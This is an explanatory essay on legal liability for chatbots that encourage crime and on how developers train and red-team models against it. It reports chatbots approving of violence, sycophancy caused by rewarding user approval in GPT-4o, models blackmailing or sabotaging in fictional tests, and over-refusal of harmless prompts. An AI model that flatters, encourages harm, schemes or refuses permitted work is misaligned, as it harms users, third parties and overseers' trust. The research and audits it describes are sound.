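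It is easier to hold speakers liable for practical instructions than for encouragement. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, though the publisher had conceded for the sake of argument that it intended criminals to use the book. If chatbot output counts as speech, developers therefore have a better defence against claims that a chatbot only encouraged a user, as in the Texas case, than against claims that it gave practical help.

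Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) records that she refused to dismiss the suit on this ground. But the Free Speech Center notes that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, so the company could have raised the defence again later in the case. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the ruling was wrong, and FIRE, a free-speech group, calls her analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The critics have a point about users, who read a chatbot's explanation of a law or a poem much as they would read a person's. It is less clear whose message a reply expresses when nobody at the company chose or saw the words.

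Plaintiffs try to avoid the problem by attacking design instead of content. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner describes a ruling against Meta over Instagram that draws this distinction. Design and content are harder to separate in a chatbot. A feature that keeps a romantic character going for weeks is fairly clearly design, but if the alleged defect is that the model approved of a killing, the objection to the design is an objection to the words it produced. Google argues in the Gavalas case that even deciding when Gemini should refuse to answer is an editorial judgement, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026). Chabba's widow argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

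Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information that others provide. The law protects a forum, for example, when a user posts a threat. The defence is harder to apply to a chatbot because its replies come from the company's own model, although a developer could argue that the model only recombines other people's text at a user's request. The National Law Review describes the defence as "highly unlikely" to succeed.

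### Foresight and the user's own choice

A plaintiff who alleges negligence must show that the developer owed a duty of care. American law generally imposes no duty to protect people from a stranger's crimes, with exceptions for some relationships. California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff* (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting at Florida State University.

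That argument is weaker where a company has already noticed a dangerous user. O'Brien reports that in June 2025 OpenAI identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for "furtherance of violent activities" and considered alerting the police. The company banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened a second one and killed eight people in British Columbia the following February. The case shows that a developer can sometimes detect danger in advance, but not how often such a warning would be right. A duty to report every violent message would also mean reporting many people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

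A California woman's suit over an alleged stalker depends on what OpenAI knew about him. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which normally covers cases such as lending a car to somebody known to be drunk. OpenAI said it suspended the man's account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, and she sued the next day. A judge then ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to hand over the chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was an emergency measure and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

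A careless developer is liable only if its carelessness caused the injury. The plaintiff must normally show that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot's replies, and that the developer remains responsible even though the user chose to commit a crime. Companies emphasize the user's choice, while plaintiffs argue that a developer is still responsible for a deliberate crime if the risk of that crime is what made its conduct careless, and that violence is an obvious risk when a chatbot encourages it.

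The first requirement may be the harder one. Given the dates in Chail's case, a plaintiff could not have blamed Replika for his plan and would have had to prove that he would have stopped without it. Gates must first prove that his wife poisoned him, though in a civil court he need only show that this is more likely than not, a lower standard than prosecutors must meet. Defamation suits avoid the difficulty because the false statement itself does the damage. In July 2026 the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss a defamation suit over Google's AI output, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026).

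### State suits and new laws

State governments can sue without having been injured themselves. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over harm to children. On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state accuses the company of aiding and abetting mass shooters and of marketing ChatGPT as safe. Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The state has also opened a separate criminal investigation.

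Aiding and abetting is hard to prove. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their services. That decision interpreted a federal law and does not bind Florida's courts on state law, and Florida can argue that ChatGPT answered the gunman's own questions. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a consumer protection suit alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Such a claim is easier to prove because it does not require showing that the advice led to any particular crime.

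California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to limit sexually explicit content shown to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The law also lets injured users sue. The protocol covers suicide and self-harm but not violence against others. If the law had applied to Chail's conversations, his message that he wanted to die should have prompted a referral to a crisis service, but his message that he was an assassin would not have required one. Another California law that took effect the same month stops developers from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. In the US Senate, Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product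 liability law to AI systems nationwide.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering the harm that Weidinger and colleagues defined. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if a technique impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The word "purposefully" may exclude most flattery, because developers seldom intend it.

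Compensation in Europe will depend partly on the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a company's servers, and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, which would help a victim attacked by a chatbot's user. Under the directive's preamble, however, information is not a product, so European courts may have to decide whether a reply that approves of a crime is defective software or just bad content.

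## How developers train and test against it, and what refusal costs

### How ratings turn into behaviour

Developers try to prevent replies that approve of wrongdoing mainly by training the model on people's opinions of its answers. The usual method is preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains how Anthropic used it.

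First, people compare answers. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they chose one. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will prefer answer a to answer b:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

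Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

quantity to maximise = r − λ × (distance from the original model)

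The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model trained toward a very high score may write text that the reward model overrates. Bai and colleagues saw this when they trained two reward models on different halves of their data. Past a certain point, the one they were using to train the language model gave its answers higher scores than the other did.

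To teach refusal, the researchers collected a separate set of comparisons. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and marked the more harmful reply in each pair so the reward model could learn to score it lower. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons were far easier to push into harmful output. A reward model trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other, but training on both sets together largely solved this.

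The same method can teach a model to agree with users. The helpfulness tasks included discussing plans and decisions, so a question about a quarrel with a girlfriend would have been treated as one of them rather than as an attempt to provoke harm. Bai and colleagues told the workers to reward honesty but otherwise let them decide what "helpful" meant. If workers preferred replies that said they were right, the reward model would have learned to score those replies highly.

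A small change in how heavily a developer weights user approval can make training favour flattery, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the reward model scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5. The developer adds a second signal for how much users like each answer, which is 0.3 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, and multiplies it by a weight w. The totals are 0.8 + 0.3w and 0.5 + 0.9w, so the flattering answer scores higher once w exceeds 0.5. Training therefore favours candour at a weight of 0.4 and flattery at 0.6, even though the reward model's own scores are the same in both cases.

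### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added a signal of this kind to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in an update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the resulting sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained more fully that the company had begun rewarding the model for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how it used memory and recent data. OpenAI believes that these changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. In the toy example, halving the weight of the main score lowers the threshold for flattery from 0.5 to 0.25.

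OpenAI said the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* adds that it endorsed harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. In another widely shared exchange, it praised someone who said they had stopped taking medication. Both replies mainly endanger the user, but a model that encourages anger and impulsive decisions can endanger other people too.

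OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it, which is consistent with the preference for flattering replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and relied on the evaluations and user trial instead. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered what the 2021 taxonomy calls malicious use, but this update could encourage people who had started with no harmful intent.

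Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with the conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if users rate it well.

Another of its plans, to let users choose among several personalities, could make matters worse for third parties, since users who enjoy agreement can choose an agreeable one. The tendency to agree also remains. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 still affirmed most people's plans, though plans to give money to charity gave it little to object to.

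### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can depend less on what raters like by writing down what the model should do, as Anthropic did in *Constitutional AI* (2022). The researchers took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests meant to provoke harmful replies. They then asked it to criticise each reply against a written principle, for example by identifying anything unethical or illegal, and to rewrite it. After several rounds, they trained the model on the rewritten replies.

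In the second stage, the model produced pairs of replies, and an AI judged which reply in each pair better fit a principle. These judgments replaced human rankings for harmlessness, but people still ranked replies for helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary preference training.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than one that had learned harmlessness from human feedback. It was also less evasive. It usually explained its objection, which gives the user a reason not to go ahead, whereas earlier crowdworkers had often rewarded replies that merely declined to answer. But the researchers found that too much of this training made the model preachy or led it to add stock reassurance that the user was valued and cared for, so an AI judge can also reward empty affirmation.

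Later work at Anthropic suggests that explaining the reasons for good behaviour matters more than giving examples of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional situations in which a model could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%, but adding the ethical reasoning to the training answers reduced it to about 3%.

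A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well. In these, a user asked for advice about a situation where they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the model gave a thoughtful answer in line with Anthropic's written principles. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the principles better. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

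This is close to how encouragement arises, since the user faces the temptation and the model advises. However, Kutasov and colleagues measured what the model itself did when it had the chance to misbehave, not whether its advice improved or users acted better after reading it. Training on good advice probably improves a model's advice, but their results don't show by how much.

### Red teaming and the "Killer Apps" audit

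Developers also look for failures by red teaming, or deliberately trying to draw harmful output from a model so they can fix it. In an early large study at Anthropic, Deep Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on models of different sizes and kinds. Only models with preference training became harder to attack as they grew. The most resistant models generated several replies and kept the least harmful one, but they often resisted attacks by being evasive.

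Outside groups now run similar tests on public products. The best known is "Killer Apps", published in March 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, together with CNN. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys and tried 18 scenarios on ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Character.AI and Replika. The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations and attacks on synagogues. The testers scored 720 replies, 72 from each chatbot.

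Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their replies. Perplexity assisted in all of its replies and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than not. Gizmodo counted refusals in 49 of Claude's 72 replies.

About 75% of all replies gave assistance, but only seven, or about 1%, explicitly encouraged violence. All seven came from the chatbot of Character.AI, the company that families in Texas and Florida had sued, and they made up a tenth of its replies. One suggested physically assaulting a politician.

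These figures probably understate how readily chatbots approve of violence, because the testers asked mostly for practical information. A chatbot can say where something is or which product to buy without commenting on the user's plan. Deciding what counts as approval also takes judgement. DeepSeek ended a conversation about rifles with "Happy (and safe) shooting!", which is ordinary politeness to a hunter but sounds like approval to someone who has hinted at an attack.

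OpenAI called the audit's method flawed and misleading. Gizmodo thought the audit was limited in scope and statistical rigour, and some of what counted as assistance, such as a map of a school campus, is easy to find elsewhere. But the testers had included signs of violent intent in the conversations, and a chatbot that detected them had good reason to stop helping. The audit seems to show how chatbots respond to a teenager who gives such signs, but not how often real users do this or how much the replies would help them.

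Tests since then have also found large differences between products. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) tested four chatbots in long conversations about harms that Canada's online safety law covers, and about one attempt in three ended in harmful content. Gemini complied with one request that Claude refused in every version. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, three in five of the 27 models covered by Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* failed. Like "Killer Apps", this benchmark measures assistance, and about a third of the replies would have been of practical use to an attacker. Open models stripped of their safety controls complied with almost every request, so a developer's training protects the public only as long as users can't remove it.

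### What refusal costs

A developer could improve any of these scores by having the model refuse more, but the model may then also refuse legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal. Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest in 2023 to measure this, using 250 safe prompts such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a computer process. Meta's Llama 2, running with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of them, while GPT-4 answered nearly all.

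OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues released in 2024, has 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. On the hardest thousand, Claude 3 Opus refused about nine in ten and GPT-4o fewer than one in ten. The rates are high partly because the researchers picked prompts that several models had already refused. Models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of almost 0.9, which suggests that models of that period got safer largely by refusing more of everything.

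Over-refusal appears to have declined since. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models refused fewer than 1% of harmless requests, though these were ordinary requests rather than ones chosen to provoke refusals.

OpenAI changed its approach that August with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that training a model when to refuse makes it depend too much on how a request sounds. It may then refuse a harmless question with alarming words in it and fully answer a dangerous one that sounds technical. Under "safe completion", training judges the answer instead. One grader scores its safety s from 0 to 1, another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

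reward = h × s

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however useful it is, because its safety score s is 0. A bare refusal is safe but gets little reward because its helpfulness score h is low. The model gets the most reward by answering as fully as it safely can or, if it has to refuse, by explaining why and offering an alternative. OpenAI's policy allows the model to answer a question about how car thieves work with a broad overview of well-known methods. The model should decline if the user states an intention to do harm, even when the information would otherwise be allowed.

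The cleanest evidence comes from two versions of one model that differed only in whether they were trained to refuse or to give safe completions. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 also did better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but the two differ in many other ways.

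The safe-completion version did worse only on openly malicious requests for help with illegal acts, where it gave unsafe answers slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think most of these were less serious.

In a less favourable outside test, 53% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse contained harmful content, compared with 43% for GPT-4, according to CCDH slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026). This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, which compared GPT-5 with o3 and mostly covered other subjects, but it is a reason not to treat them as proof of general safety. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes an approach similar to OpenAI's but stricter about refusal, which preserves the model's refusals and steers them towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

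### Refusing to help while approving of the act

A model can refuse to help with an act and still approve of it. For example, it could tell a man that his business partner deserves to suffer and then decline to explain how to hurt him. A filter that checked only for instructions would also have let through the reply in the Texas case about children who kill their parents.

OpenAI's policy has a similar gap. Its test for illegal acts is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to harm, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or ideas. Telling the restaurant owner that he deserves the waiters' tips gives him no practical help, so the reply could score well on safety, and he would probably find it helpful. The helpfulness grader considers the user's underlying well-being, but the waiters are not the user. OpenAI's general rules for its models discourage sycophancy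 and may catch such a reply, but those rules are separate from the limit on assistance.

The audits also suggest that discouraging violence is a separate skill from refusing to help with it. In "Killer Apps", Claude discouraged the supposed attacker in 76% of its replies, or about 55 of 72, but refused in only 49, so it argued against violence without refusing in at least six. The average across all ten chatbots was about 12%, and the other nine discouraged violence in about one reply in twenty. Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time but did not consistently discourage users.

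Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) looked more directly at approval in *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*. At the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, they gave ten chatbots prompts expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants and coded about 1,800 replies. Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave 162 high-risk replies out of 180. Among mainstream chatbots, one reply in 30 was high-risk, and companion chatbots were riskier than general ones.

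The high-risk replies more often validated a conspiracy theory or a grievance than called for violence, and many replies mixed correction with validation. Mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale as conversations went on, and only Claude consistently calmed the conversation down. The mainstream chatbots' safeguards did not get noticeably stronger as the prompts moved closer to action.

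Dukić and colleagues recommend that developers offer more than refusals and account bans, such as referrals to people who can help. Jaswant Singh Chail's case partly supports this. In the castle grounds, he remembered the chatbot's reply that his purpose was to live. He could not have received that reply if the chatbot had ended the conversation when he called himself an assassin. But the chatbot had also praised his plan, and it would have been better for it to keep talking to him and object to the plan.

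A newer benchmark tests the two abilities separately. Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand, described it to Jankowicz (2026) in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* In some conversations, a user seeks information, and the model should notice the danger and hold back. In others, the user airs a grievance, and the model should avoid making it more extreme. The foundation tested 11 chatbots and counted a conversation as a failure if most of its human judges did. It did not require unanimity because people disagree about when venting becomes dangerous. A developer who trains a model on the judges' ratings has to settle the same disagreement.
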